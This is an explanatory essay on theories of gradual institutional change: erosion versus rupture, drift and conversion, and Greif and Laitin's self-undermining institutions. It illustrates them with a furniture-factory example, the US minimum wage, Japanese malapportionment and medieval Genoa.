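# Gradual institutional change and when slow erosion of control ends in rupture

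## What counts as slow erosion and what counts as rupture

Institutional change is a change in the rules by which people make collective decisions and divide power. Political scientists long studied mainly dramatic cases, such as revolutions, coups and new constitutions after a lost war. More recent work covers slow cases, in which a parliament, a court or a pension system keeps its name and most of its rules while power over the outcome moves to somebody else. Some of these slow processes end in a sudden break, some finish without one, and some reverse. A separate body of theory, much of it from economics, models how sudden change follows long periods of stability. To predict how a slow process will end, we need to combine this theory with the work on slow cases, but first we need to define "slow", "sudden" and "control".

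### Rules and real power

An institution is a lasting set of rules, norms or procedures that shapes behaviour and distributes power. This definition is close to that of the economist Douglass North, who described institutions as "humanly devised constraints that shape human behavior". In *Erosion or decay?*, a study of how democracies lose quality, Gerschewski (2021) finds North's definition broad enough for most schools of thought. It covers written law, such as election rules, and unwritten norms, such as treating the opposition fairly.

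Suppose a woman owns a furniture factory and employs a manager. The company's rules require her signature on every large contract, which gives her formal control, the authority that rules assign to an actor. Effective control is an actor's real ability to decide outcomes and to reverse what others have decided. In the early years she has both. She reads the contracts and knows the suppliers, and when she refuses to sign, the manager comes back with something better. Fifteen years later she still signs, but the manager has picked the suppliers, hired the staff and built an accounting system that only he understands. If she refused, there would be no alternative contract, and nobody else could draft one. She has lost most of her effective control, even though her formal control hasn't changed.

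An owner who trusts a good manager may refuse nothing for fifteen years and still have full control, because she could refuse and enforce her decision. Counting refusals therefore doesn't show whether an owner has lost control. Effective control depends on what would happen if she refused, so it is hard to observe until she does. An observer who has only the rulebook, or only the signed contracts, can miss its erosion entirely.

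Slow erosion is any gradual loss of effective control, whether or not the rules change. A rupture is an abrupt, openly visible break in who holds control or under what rules, and it is fast compared with the erosion before it. A collapse that takes a month is therefore a rupture if it follows thirty years of erosion, but probably not if the whole conflict lasted six weeks.

The owner's loss of control in the factory reinforces itself. Every contract that the manager handles teaches him something that the owner does not learn, so the next contract goes to him as well. Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that early steps make it harder to leave the path, and an arrangement can outlast the reasons for it. Many writers use the term for almost any influence of the past, but *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* reserves it for processes that are both self-reinforcing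 and endogenous (arising from the institution's own working) rather than exogenous (coming from outside it). Older accounts used path dependence mostly to explain why institutions persist, and attributed change to occasional upheavals. Thelen (1999), in *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics*, objected to analysing stability and change separately, and the factory example supports her. The owner is comfortable and the manager gets his way, so nobody there has a reason to change the signing rule, and the same feedback that keeps the rule in place also makes it less effective.

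### Where the cause sits and how fast it works

People who argue about whether a change was gradual often confuse three questions: how fast the cause worked, how fast the outcome appeared, and whether the cause came from inside or outside the institution. *Explanations of Institutional Change* (Gerschewski, 2021) classifies causes by their source and, separately, by their time horizon, which gives four kinds of explanation. It rejects the usual assumption that sudden changes come from outside shocks and slow ones from internal wear.

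| Source of the cause | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | Outside shock (well studied) | Erosion (neglected) |
| Endogenous | Endogenous rupture (neglected) | Decay (well studied) |

The classic explanation of institutional change is a sudden outside shock. A war or a financial crash interrupts a long stable period and opens a critical juncture, a short time in which choices have an unusually large and lasting effect. Gerschewski writes that this account has always been weak on the interruption itself, because researchers could say a good deal about the long stable phases before and after it but rather little about how it came about.

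Thelen and her co-authors pioneered the study of gradual change from inside institutions, identifying modes such as drift, layering, conversion and displacement. Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, credits theories of this kind with showing how political actors renegotiate an institution over the long run, though he thinks they leave the institution's own causal effect underdeveloped. Gerschewski's examples in *Erosion or decay?* include the political scientist Milan Svolik's work on elections, where voters must weigh democratic principle and party interest at once. In Svolik's experiments in Turkey, Venezuela and the United States, a significant share of people put party first, which leaves an elected leader room to weaken the rules under which he was elected, even without pressure from an outside force.

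Gradual pressure from outside has received much less attention. The clearest argument of this type reverses a theory by Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who proposed that close ties to democracies help to democratise a country. In the reversed version, trade, communication and cultural ties to autocracies give those autocracies leverage to wear a democracy down. This is plausible, but Gerschewski found no systematic evidence for it. He also warns against reading "exogenous" as "foreign", since a country's own army can be an outside force if the institution under study is its electoral system.

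The remaining case is a sudden break from inside, and Brexit may be one. Barzachka, in *The case of Brexit*, asks how a member state could leave the European Union when membership creates path-dependent ties and no outside shock had occurred, and concludes that neither the theory of shocks nor most theories of gradual internal change can fully account for it. *The collapse of cooperation* describes a more general way for an institution to break from inside. Cooperation makes a group richer and its affairs more complex, and if people's capacity to decide collectively does not grow in proportion, the institution can collapse because of its own success. The paper also finds that institutions break up under different conditions from those under which they arose.

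Most research covers sudden outside shocks and gradual internal decay, which sit in opposite corners of the table. The other two corners, gradual outside pressure and sudden internal rupture, form the "missing diagonal" that Gerschewski says current research tends to overlook. He asks in particular for research on endogenous ruptures. Such research is useful because a researcher who takes suddenness as proof of an outside shock will search the weeks before a collapse for a trigger, nearly always find one, and stop looking. The explanation will then omit whatever had been building up inside the institution for twenty years.

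### Erosion and decay

Gerschewski distinguishes two kinds of gradual change by their cause. Erosion is exogenous, as when wind or water wears away a stone. Decay is endogenous, as when a radioactive element breaks down because it is inherently unstable. Most writers on democracy ignore the difference and call both "erosion", and he observes that the word is popular even though few of their arguments actually involve an outside cause.

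His distinction is useful, but the common usage is too well established to change, and the actor loses control either way. From here on, "slow erosion" therefore covers both, with the source of the cause noted separately where it makes a difference.

Whether the causes are external or internal can affect the timing of an institution's decline. Gerschewski distinguishes tempo (how much an institution loses per unit of time), duration (how long the process lasts) and acceleration (how the tempo changes). He hypothesizes that outside pressure tends to work at a steady tempo, whereas internal processes tend to speed up because they contain feedback loops. He says this hypothesis still needs systematic testing.

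Some invented numbers show how much would follow from that. An actor starts with 100 points of effective control. Steady outside pressure that removes 2 points a year needs fifty years to finish the job. Now let the loss begin at the same 2 points a year but grow by a quarter every year, because each loss makes the next one easier. After eight years about 40 points have gone. The other 60 follow in less than four. Someone who watched only the last stretch would go looking for whatever had happened in year nine, and nothing had. Even so, this is acceleration and not yet rupture, since nobody need have noticed anything and no rule need have changed. (The half-life image fits the hypothesis badly, incidentally. A radioactive sample loses half of what remains in each period, so the loss keeps getting smaller. It is a good picture of where the cause sits and a poor one of the timing.)

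Whether a cause is internal (endogenous) or external (exogenous) depends on where the analyst draws the borders of the institution. The Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos built a patronage system that still weakens the country's parties. Gerschewski treats this as an exogenous cause because it predates the present democratic institutions. A historian who treated the Philippine state since the 1960s as one institution would have to call the same patronage endogenous. Neither is mistaken, but they can't compare results until they notice that they have drawn the borders differently.

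### Slow causes with fast outcomes

Gerschewski's table has one time axis, which is not quite enough for explaining when erosion ends in rupture, because a pressure can build for decades and produce its result in a week. In *Politics in Time*, the political scientist Paul Pierson gives the cause and the outcome separate time horizons, and he illustrates the scheme with examples from nature. *Tempo of change* (2008), a blog essay on the pace of historical processes, recommends the scheme.

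| | Outcome appears fast | Outcome appears slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Cause works fast | Tornado | Meteorite strike, followed by extinctions |
| Cause works slowly | Earthquake | Global warming |

Tornadoes and earthquakes both do their damage quickly, but a tornado also forms quickly, while the strain behind an earthquake builds along the fault for decades or centuries. The damage alone doesn't show which kind of history came before it. The difference matters a great deal for prediction, because the strain could have been measured as it built. *Study of policy development* makes a related criticism of social science in general, that researchers who take a "snapshot" of what particular actors do at one moment cannot see processes that need time to unfold.

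Slow erosion that ends in rupture is the earthquake case in Pierson's table. Its cause may lie inside the institution or outside it, so Pierson's table and Gerschewski's address different questions, and a full description needs both. An endogenous rupture can follow a long period of endogenous decay. Gerschewski allows for this when he says that his typology can also capture explanations in which several types of change follow one another. Causes can also combine. *Tempo of change* describes crises that arise where two cycles of change intersect, when neither cycle would have created so severe a crisis by itself, and compares them to the vibration that brought down the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940. Engineers now tend to describe the bridge's failure differently, but the point about social crises doesn't depend on that comparison.

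Measures of democratic regression tend to miss the early stages of slow erosion. Under Croissant and Haynes's definition, which Gerschewski discusses, an episode of regression begins with a 10 per cent fall in the indices of V-Dem, a research project that scores countries on how democratic they are. It ends after four years of stagnation or with a substantial recovery. The rule is clear and easy to apply, but Gerschewski notes that profound changes have already taken hold in a country by the time such a broad index has dropped by a tenth. The episode leaves out any erosion that built up before the index reached that threshold.

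### Three endings

In the factory example, the owner finally gets scared and dismisses the manager. Within a week he has left with the designers and the two largest customers, and she is left with only the building. This is a rupture, and it would also be one if the dismissal worked and she were running the factory herself within days, because the term refers to the break, regardless of who ends up in control.

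In a transfer without rupture, effective control passes to another actor without an abrupt break, often while the formal arrangements stay the same. For example, a manager may make all the decisions while the owner signs them until she retires and her daughter signs them after that.

In a reversal, the weakened actor regains effective control, again without an abrupt break. She hires an accountant, learns the books over a couple of years, and starts sending back contracts, which return with the changes she wanted.

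These labels apply only as of some date. A transfer that looks complete in year twenty may end in rupture in year twenty-five because the daughter is less patient than her mother, and an erosion still under way has not yet had any of the three endings. Some endings are also easier to see than others. Ruptures have dates and witnesses, but an institution where a transfer is complete may look to outsiders as if it is in perfect order, so a list of remembered cases will probably contain too many ruptures.

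### The same history at two speeds

*A theory of gradual institutional change (2009)* describes how governments reformed the British House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, in measured steps. A Liberal government cut its powers in 1911. A Conservative government added life peers, whose seats do not pass to their heirs, in 1958, and a Labour government removed most of the hereditary members around the turn of the century. These reforms count as gradual change because they were spread over ninety years and the chamber was still sitting at the end.

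Before the Parliament Act of August 1911, the House of Lords could reject any bill outright. Afterwards, it could only delay most bills for about two years and money bills for a month. Measured in weeks and judged by the written rules, this was an abrupt and very public break in who had the final say over legislation.

Judging by effective control leads to a third answer, which varies by subject. On taxation, the Lords had by custom deferred to the elected Commons for generations, and when they broke that custom by rejecting the 1909 budget, they set off the crisis that led to the loss of their veto. Here the 1911 Act mostly formalized a loss of control that had happened long before. On other legislation, the Lords still had a working veto before the Act. They had used it to block a bill for Irish self-government in 1893, and after 1911 they could only have delayed such a bill, so here the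 Act made a real break. The claim that slow erosion "ended in rupture" is therefore informative only if it specifies whose control eroded, over which decisions, and across how many years.

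## How rules lose their effect without being abolished

In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), a volume of studies on the economies of rich democracies, Streeck and Thelen described five ways in which institutions change gradually. They complained in the introduction that other scholars tended to understate such changes or record them as small adjustments that kept the existing system going. In *A theory of gradual institutional change*, James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen later kept four of the five modes and predicted where each one occurs.

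### Telling the modes apart

Mahoney and Thelen sort cases into four types by what has happened to the old rules and whether new ones have been added. In displacement, new rules replace the old ones. In layering, the old rules remain and new ones are added on top of them or beside them. In drift and conversion, the rules stay the same but their effect changes. Drift occurs when people neglect the rules while circumstances change, and conversion occurs when people deliberately put the rules to a new use.

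Suppose the furniture company's rulebook requires the owner's signature on every contract above £50,000. In displacement, the company deletes this rule and lets the manager sign. The other three kinds of change leave the rule in the rulebook. In layering, the company adds a second rule that lets the manager alone renew existing contracts, and ten years later nearly all contracts are renewals. In drift, timber merchants switch from yearly to monthly contracts, so few exceed £50,000, and nobody lowers the threshold. In conversion, the manager's staff begin to treat the owner's signature as proof that she has received a contract rather than that she agrees to it.

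Displacement is the mode people usually associate with revolutions, but it can also be slow. Mahoney and Thelen point to China and Cuba, where market arrangements competed with state-controlled ones and gained ground as more people switched to them. The arrangement that takes over may already have existed. *Beyond Continuity* gives the liberalisation of some markets in the 1980s as an example, according to *Characterising institutional change* (2011), a blog summary of its typology. Liberal practices had previously been subordinate, and they became dominant.

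Mahoney and Thelen illustrate layering with public pensions in Europe. Social Democrats stopped conservatives from dismantling these pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary private pensions alongside. The conservatives hoped the balance would eventually shift towards the private schemes.

Conversion needs a rule that people can read in more than one way. The one-line commerce clause of the US Constitution lets Congress regulate trade among the states. Reformers used it to support labour rights in the 1930s and civil rights in the 1960s, and from the 1990s the Supreme Court under William Rehnquist used it to limit Congress's power. Conversion can also make a weak rule strong. In 1964 Congress created a commission against job discrimination and, more or less deliberately, gave it very little power. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and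 judges interpreted the law so broadly that it became one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. This eroded the control of employers who had counted on a weak commission.

The test works less well for enforcement. Mahoney and Thelen treat it as drift when one US president enforces workplace safety law strictly and the next hardly enforces it. But a president who appoints lenient officials to help employers is also redeploying the law, which would make it conversion. The difference depends on the president's intent, which outsiders often cannot establish.

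### Why a veto stops repeal but not drift

Mahoney and Thelen predict the mode of change from two conditions, in a scheme adapted from the political scientist Jacob Hacker. The first is whether defenders of the existing rules have strong means of blocking change, either because a few of them are very powerful or because a proposal must pass many stages at which someone can stop it. The second is how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rules.

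| Vetoes | Discretion | Expected mode | Typical change agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Little | Layering | Subversives |
| Strong | Much | Drift | Parasitic symbionts |
| Weak | Little | Displacement | Insurrectionaries |
| Weak | Much | Conversion | Opportunists |

If a rule's defenders are weak, opponents can replace the rule when it is precise, or convert it to their own ends when it is vague. Strong defenders can prevent replacement, and Mahoney and Thelen argue that such defenders can usually prevent active conversion too, because their veto extends to how officials apply the rule. Opponents can then only add something beside the old rule or let it go out of date.

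A veto protects a rule against repeal by letting its holder block any proposal to repeal it. Drift changes a rule's effect without a proposal that anyone could block, as when prices rise or people move to the cities. To prevent this, the rule's defenders must pass a measure of their own, which other people can veto. Many monarchies declined in this way, as parliaments developed around royal powers that kings failed to defend.

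Even people who have the votes to repeal an outdated rule may leave it alone. Hall, in *Historical Institutionalism in Rationalist and Sociological Perspective*, draws on the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle's idea of a "wedge of uncertainty". Legislators may see that a new procedure would help them win today's vote, but they cannot tell how it would affect them on later issues, so they keep the old one. Hall thinks this applies well beyond legislatures. If so, it would help explain why so many old rules survive after they have lost their effect.

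### Four kinds of change agent

Each mode in the table has a typical agent. Mahoney and Thelen define these agents by whether they want to preserve the institution and whether they follow its rules. These are roles, so the same person can be an opportunist in one institution and an insurrectionary in another.

Insurrectionaries want to get rid of the institution and say so openly. They aim to displace it quickly but will accept slow displacement if they have to.

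Subversives want to get rid of an institution, but they obey its rules while they wait and build alternatives at its edges. Tulia Falleti's study of Brazil describes campaigners for a municipal health service who infiltrated the existing institutions under military rule. The universal, decentralised system that emerged with the return to democracy was based on what they had already built locally.

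Symbionts benefit from an institution that other people made, and they want it to last. Parasitic symbionts exploit it in ways that defeat its purpose, which weakens it over time. Mutualistic symbionts break the letter of a rule to serve its spirit, which can strengthen the institution.

Opportunists have no settled view about whether the institution should survive. They usually do nothing to change it, which helps its defenders, but they exploit openings in its rules when they find them. In the early 1980s, France's Socialist government passed the Auroux laws to strengthen the country's weak trade unions. Employers used ambiguities in these laws to set up forms of employee representation inside their firms, which competed with the unions and weakened them further.

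### The minimum wage as a case of drift

Congress set the US federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour from July 2009, and it was still $7.25 in the autumn of 2025. Consumer prices rose by about half over those sixteen years, so an hour's work at the minimum wage in 2025 bought what about $4.83 had bought in 2009, a cut of one third. Congress would have had to raise the wage to about $10.90 to restore its original purchasing power. Inflation averaged only about 2.5 per cent a year, so in a typical year the wage lost less than twenty cents an hour in purchasing power.

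A proposal in 2009 to cut the US federal minimum wage by a third would almost certainly have failed. It would have needed the approval of the House of Representatives, in practice sixty of the hundred votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Congress instead left the wage unchanged, and inflation cut its real value by the same amount without a vote. Restoring that value required the same approvals, and in 2021 a proposal to raise the wage in steps to $15 failed in the Senate. Congress had dealt with the same problem in Social Security, the public pension system, by automatically linking benefits to prices from 1975, so benefits keep their value even when Congress does nothing.

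Thirty states and the District of Columbia have set minimum wages above the federal level, which has moved the decision there from Congress to state governments or voters. Elsewhere, employers and the labour market now determine more of the lowest wages. Congress keeps its formal control and could regain much of its effective control by passing a single law.

The federal minimum wage, a textbook case of drift, does not fit the prediction table. A wage fixed in dollars leaves almost no discretion, and the vetoes are strong, so the table predicts layering. States did add some layering by setting their own minimum wages. But the federal rule also drifted, because it was exact. A law that required "a decent wage" would have let officials adjust the figure. The mismatch seems to arise because Mahoney and Thelen use "drift" both for rules that fall behind events and for rules that officials stop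 enforcing, and only slack enforcement needs discretion. Capoccia mentions that later work by Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) uses a related condition, how precisely a rule is written. That looks like the better guide for cases like this one.

### Hacker on American social policy

Hacker made drift a central idea in welfare state research with a 2004 article and "Policy Drift", his chapter in *Beyond Continuity*. Earlier research had found that conservative governments mostly failed to dismantle social programmes. Paul Pierson had argued this about Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, whose plans met opposition from voters who liked their benefits. Hacker agreed that most of the large American programmes had survived, but he asked how much protection they still gave.

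He answered that the programmes gave less protection because the risks had changed. Jobs and families had become less stable and medical care cost more, but the programmes still reflected the conditions of an earlier period. Employers, who provide much of American health insurance and many pensions, also took on less of the risk, replacing pensions that guaranteed an income with savings accounts whose value depends on the market. Opponents of the welfare state could therefore get much of what they wanted by blocking proposals to update it, without having to win a vote to abolish anything.

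Every claim of drift depends on a baseline. For his, Hacker has to assume that the programmes were meant to protect people against insecurity in general. A critic could reply that Congress promised specific benefits to specific groups and kept that promise, so the growth of other risks was a new problem rather than a failure of the old rules. The minimum wage raises the same question in a milder form, since Congress set a fixed amount when it could have chosen a formula. For a study of control, the best baseline is probably what the actor could decide or prevent at the start, because researchers can establish that without agreeing on what the rule was for.

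### Drift that somebody wants

Some actors depend on drift, even though it can look like an oversight. After the Second World War, millions of people in Japan moved from the countryside to the cities. The Liberal Democratic Party, which was strong in rural areas, held on to power partly by not moving seats in the Diet, the national parliament, to where the voters now lived.

Suppose two districts each have 200,000 voters and one seat. If 80,000 voters move from the rural district to the urban one, a rural vote counts for about 2.3 times as much as an urban one, because 120,000 rural voters now elect as many members as 280,000 urban voters. The law has not changed. In Japan's lower-house election of 1972, a vote in the most favoured district carried almost five times the weight of a vote in the least favoured. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that this was unconstitutional, but it let the result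 stand.

Correcting the electoral map required a vote in the Diet, whose members owed their seats to the uncorrected map. The longer the governing party waited, the more it gained from the distortion and the safer its majority became, which it could use to block a correction. The distortion therefore reinforced itself as long as the party did nothing. It shrank after the electoral reform of 1994, which came after the party had lost office.

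Kenya's land registry fared worse. In a chapter of the same volume as Mahoney and Thelen's essay, Ato Onoma describes how fraudsters exploited people's trust in title deeds by selling them forged ones. The fraudsters were parasitic symbionts in a pure form, since a forged deed is worth money only as long as people believe in deeds. Politicians did not stop the fraud, and some copied it, offering to protect property in exchange for political support. By 2004 the registration of titles had fallen into disrepute.

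Onoma shows that the frauds began before the return of multiparty politics in 1991, the outside shock that many Kenyans blamed. Similar frauds had taken place in the 1970s. In May 1991, months before the announcement of multiparty democracy, the High Court had already cancelled hundreds of title deeds, and a newspaper writer was asking whether a title still guaranteed ownership.

### Can anyone measure the modes?

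Philip Rocco and Chloe Thurston (2014), in *From Metaphors to Measures*, object that the names of the modes are metaphors and that researchers lack clear indicators for recognising them. They propose observable measures. If one researcher can classify the behaviour of lenient safety inspectors as drift and another can classify it as conversion, a count of how often each mode occurs will partly depend on who does the counting.

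Researchers can observe at least two things about drift. One is the gap between what a rule achieves now and what it achieved earlier, which is easy to calculate for a wage or an electoral district. The other is whether people knew about the gap and blocked attempts to close it. The Senate's refusal in 2021 is evidence of this for the minimum wage, as are the many years in which the Diet left its electoral map alone. Conversion is harder to measure because it happens through interpretation, and a new interpretation can take hold case by case. Capoccia adds that the discretion in the prediction table is also difficult to measure, except where a rule sets an exact number.

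In *Studying Incremental Institutional Change*, Jeroen van der Heijden and Johanna Kuhlmann (2017) reviewed research that used the theory between 2005 and 2015 and found that scholars had applied it unevenly. This affects how far the prediction table can be relied on. Labeling a known case shows that the label is usable. To test the prediction, researchers would have to measure vetoes and discretion without knowing how the institution later changed, and then check which mode followed.

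In defence of the theory, Mahoney and Thelen presented it as a set of propositions for others to test, and wrote that only the analysis of actual cases could settle its value. The labels are also useful before there are good measurements of what they describe. For example, someone who knows about drift will ask how prices or populations have changed since a rule was written.

### When institutions resist

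Capoccia thinks these theories neglect an institution's own effect on events, and describes two ways the people in charge of it can hold off pressure from below.

First, many connected rules can use the same categories. When election law, employment law and police practice all divide people or activities in the same way, the public gets used to the division, and judges and officials risk their reputations if they depart from it. Evan Lieberman and Prerna Singh measured this by giving a country one point for each of nine policy areas, including censuses, identity cards and marriage law, in which its rules use ethnic categories.

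Capoccia's example is West Germany, whose 1949 constitution separates legitimate politics from activities that threaten the democratic order. The rules on parties, public assembly and civil service jobs all make the same distinction. It was bitterly disputed, especially when civil servants were politically vetted in the 1970s, but the Constitutional Court approved the vetting in 1975 and the distinction remained. The government asked the court to ban the far-right NPD in 2001, but the case failed because the police had filled the party with informers. In 2017 the court refused a second request because the party was too weak to achieve its aims, but it still found those aims hostile to the constitution, so the distinction survived even though the ban was not used.

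The second way is control over timing. A scandal can make the public angry enough to force reform onto the agenda, but if the people in charge decide when to act, they can appoint a committee and wait, because public attention rarely lasts. In the mid-1990s, the Dutch government wanted to strengthen the rights of small shareholders. It negotiated with the managers' associations for two years and reached a compromise much closer to what the managers wanted. By then the newspapers had lost interest, and lobbying kept even the compromise from becoming law.

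Capoccia's cases illustrate some of the ways an institution can hold firm, and he does not claim that they cover them all. They do show that gradual loss of control is not the norm for every institution. His argument is stronger against conversion than against drift, because judges who apply a rule consistently can prevent people from giving it a new meaning but cannot keep prices from rising or voters from moving. Delay can even make drift worse. Managers who put off a reform for two years keep the rules they like, but the Japanese governing party did the same, and its electoral map became more distorted every year.

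### Exhaustion and the missing ending

Mahoney and Thelen left out one mode, exhaustion. Capoccia quotes Streeck's later definition, in which an institution "withers away" because it has overextended itself and can no longer do what people created it to do. Streeck and Thelen set exhaustion apart from the other four modes because it leads to breakdown, although they describe this breakdown as gradual.

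*Liberalization by Exhaustion* applies the idea to the German welfare state and vocational training system. For decades the state, employers and unions had dealt with each other as rough equals and settled matters by consensus. According to the article, the system demanded more resources than it could sustain, and the strain made the relationship unequal and conflictual. This internally caused change is decay in Gerschewski's sense.

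A simplified early-retirement scheme, again with invented numbers, shows how the strain can build. A hundred people pay into the scheme while they work, and each early pension costs half a wage. With ten people retired, the other ninety must each pay about 6 per cent of their wages. With twenty retired, the rate is 12.5 per cent, and with thirty it is 21 per cent. Each group of ten raises the rate by more than the last because it adds pensions and leaves fewer people to pay for them. If higher labour costs also lead employers to send more older workers into early retirement, the rate rises again.

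Exhaustion comes closer to explaining a break than anything else in the theory, but it does not fully explain one. The arithmetic shows that the scheme cannot continue on the same terms forever, but not whether the members will agree to a lower pension in year eight, pay reluctantly for another twenty years, or all leave at once. Streeck and Thelen describe a gradual breakdown, so their account does not cover a sudden one.

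Mahoney and Thelen mention sudden outcomes in passing. They cite Pierson's remark that subversives are like "termites in the basement", whose gradual work comes to light all at once. They also cite Dan Slater's study of Indonesia, where President Suharto concentrated power by balancing the country's institutions against each other. This weakened their ability to use force independently, which prepared the way for the regime's later collapse. But the prediction table includes neither kind of sudden outcome.

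The drift cases in this section had different outcomes. The American minimum wage lost a third of its value without a crisis, the Japanese electoral map was partly corrected after a change of government, and Kenya's title deeds lost the trust that had made them valuable. Vetoes and discretion affect how people can change a rule. To predict a break, a theory would also need to account for how many people still find the institution worth obeying and how that number changes as the institution operates. The economist Avner Greif and the political scientist David Laitin took up this problem.

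## How an institution can undermine itself while behaviour stays the same

In game theory, an institution is self-enforcing if people follow its rules without a police force because obeying is each person's best choice, given what everyone else is doing. This explains stability well but makes change from within look impossible, because if obeying is everyone's best choice today and nothing outside the institution changes, nobody has a reason to stop tomorrow. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, set out to show how an institution can still bring about its own end, and why people may behave as before until late in the process.

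### Conditions that the institution itself changes

Whether obeying an institution's rules benefits people depends on conditions such as how rich they are, how many of them take part and how much they care about the future. Models usually hold these conditions fixed. Greif and Laitin observe that over decades an institution alters some of them. A peace agreement between rival families, for example, lets trade grow, which gives each family more to gain by seizing the town. They call such a condition a quasi-parameter. It is fixed in the short run, but the institution that depends on it slowly changes it.

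In this model, people obey because obeying is their best response to one another. Their obedience has side effects, which move the quasi-parameters a little every year. The institution is self-reinforcing if this movement widens the range of circumstances in which obeying is the best response, and self-undermining if it narrows that range. Either way, people keep obeying until circumstances fall outside the range. An institution whose range keeps narrowing will eventually fail, and in the meantime smaller and smaller outside shocks are enough to end it.

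This range differs from the benefit people get. Public pensions help people live longer and give them less reason to have children to support them in old age. Both effects leave fewer workers per pensioner, so the expected return on contributions falls. But they also raise the share of older voters, which increases political support for pensions. For this reason, the early-retirement scheme described earlier might survive even after it stops being financially sustainable.

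### A worked example

Suppose two families run a harbour together. Each earns 3 a year while both keep their agreement. If the agreement breaks down, each guards its own quay and earns 1 a year from then on. Either family can betray the other by seizing the tolls. This brings it a one-time gain of T but ends the agreement, so it earns 1 a year afterwards.

How the families weigh the future depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of income next year. At δ = 0.75, an income of 3 a year forever is worth 3/(1 − δ) = 12 today. Betrayal is worth T + δ/(1 − δ), or T + 3. Keeping the agreement is the better choice, or at least as good, if

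3/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δ/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − 3)/(T − 1).

Now let each year of cooperation bring more trade through the harbour, which raises T by 0.25. For simplicity, the yearly income stays at 3.

| Year | T | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of betrayal | Discount factor needed | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 0.33 | Both cooperate |
| 9 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 0.60 | Both cooperate |
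| 17 | 8 | 12 | 11 | 0.71 | Both cooperate |
| 21 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 0.75 | Both cooperate |
| 22 | 9.25 | 12 | 12.25 | 0.76 | Betrayal |

An observer would see the two families keep their word for twenty-one years, with no sign in their conduct that the advantage of doing so was shrinking from 5 to nothing. The agreement also becomes more fragile long before it fails. If a plague made both families care less about the future and δ dropped to 0.6, the agreement would survive in year 5, when T is 5, but collapse in year 13, when T is 7. A historian would probably blame the collapse on the plague rather than on the rise in T.

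If both families knew from the start that T would pass 9 in year 22, each would expect betrayal that year. Neither would then have any later cooperation to protect in year 21, so both would betray then, and by the same reasoning in year 20, and so on back to the beginning. Greif and Laitin prove this for their own version of the game, in which the reward for cooperating shrinks instead of the temptation growing. Cooperation that undermines itself therefore starts only if the players don't know that it does so, and it then lasts for a while before collapsing.

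Suppose instead that only one family can work out where T is heading. Its best strategy is to keep the agreement for twenty years, say nothing, and seize the tolls in year 21, one year before its partner would have done so. Its behaviour before then gives no warning either. Greif and Laitin remark that people who notice an institution being undermined often have little incentive to tell others, and that the institution collapses when they start to act on what they know.

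### Why people go on obeying

Greif and Laitin give three reasons why a small shift in conditions rarely changes behaviour. The first is that most people cannot observe the conditions a rule depends on, or work out what would follow if those conditions changed. They judge by what others do, and as long as others behave as expected, they can sensibly assume that conditions have not changed.

People also have limited attention. A settled rule is useful in large part because it saves them from thinking each decision through, so they don't re-examine the rule each time they apply it. They may miss a change they could easily have noticed if they had looked.

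Even people who notice the change face a coordination problem. Several new patterns of behaviour might work, but nobody knows which one the others would adopt. The old rule is the only one they can all expect each other to follow. Anyone who tried to organise a switch would have to do the work and settle who gains and who loses.

For these reasons, people may keep obeying even after it has stopped being their best choice. In the harbour example, the families may not calculate T every year. If neither does so until year 30, T will have reached 11.25, and the gain from betrayal will be well above the level at which the agreement stopped making sense. Greif and Laitin therefore expect change that is "in actuality evolutionary but apparently abrupt", with a crisis revealing that the old behaviour is no longer the best choice. They expect people to build the new arrangement largely from the organisations,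 beliefs and habits that survive the old one.

This also affects when researchers start to record decay. Ferrara (2022), in *The Development of Political Institutions*, associates institutional decay with major defections, which destabilise an institution and weaken its hold on behaviour. Defections are easy to observe but come late, as does the 10 per cent fall that marks an episode of democratic regression. In the harbour, researchers would count no defections for twenty-one years.

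### Whether the parties can see it

An institution that undermines itself can also change without a crisis. If the parties can observe a quasi-parameter and understand why it matters, Greif and Laitin expect them to change the rules deliberately, by agreeing on new ones or creating a new organisation. If they cannot, change comes only when somebody experiments or someone with better information acts on it.

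In the harbour, families who realise that T is approaching 9 could each leave a deposit worth 3 with a neutral third party and forfeit it if they cheat. Betrayal would then be worth T instead of T + 3, and the agreement would hold until T reached 12, which would take another twelve years. The deposit would not stop T from rising, so they would eventually need a larger one.

People may understand exactly what is wrong with an institution and still prefer to leave it alone. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, in *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence*, describe institutions that persist because people fear that an initial reform would be followed by less favourable changes. Vetoes can also hold up a reform that many people want.

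### Genoa and Venice

Greif and Laitin draw their main historical evidence from Venice and Genoa, two Italian trading cities that looked much alike in the eleventh century. In both, an oligarchy of powerful clans chose leaders who were subject to the law. Both prospered as Muslim and Byzantine naval power declined around the Mediterranean. Yet Genoa's political order repeatedly collapsed into civil war, while Venice's lasted.

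Genoa's residents formed a self-governing commune around 1096, under elected consuls who represented the main clans. Two clans were strong enough to hope to rule alone, but each held back because the other could fight. This deterrence kept the peace, and peace made the city richer, which made control of it more valuable. Each clan feared that a moment of weakness would invite an attack, so the clans bought land and fortified whole quarters of the city, built networks of clients, and taught their members to avenge any insult to the clan.

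From 1154 the Holy Roman Emperor, Frederick Barbarossa, tried to regain control of northern Italy. This threat left Genoa's two clans with little to gain by attacking each other, so they cooperated, acquired possessions overseas and turned Genoa into a city that lived by long-distance trade. In 1164 civil wars in Germany unexpectedly drew the emperor away. The outside threat was now as low as it had been before 1154, when Genoa had been at peace, but this time the city fell into a long civil war. The fighting between 1189 and 1194 endangered its existence.

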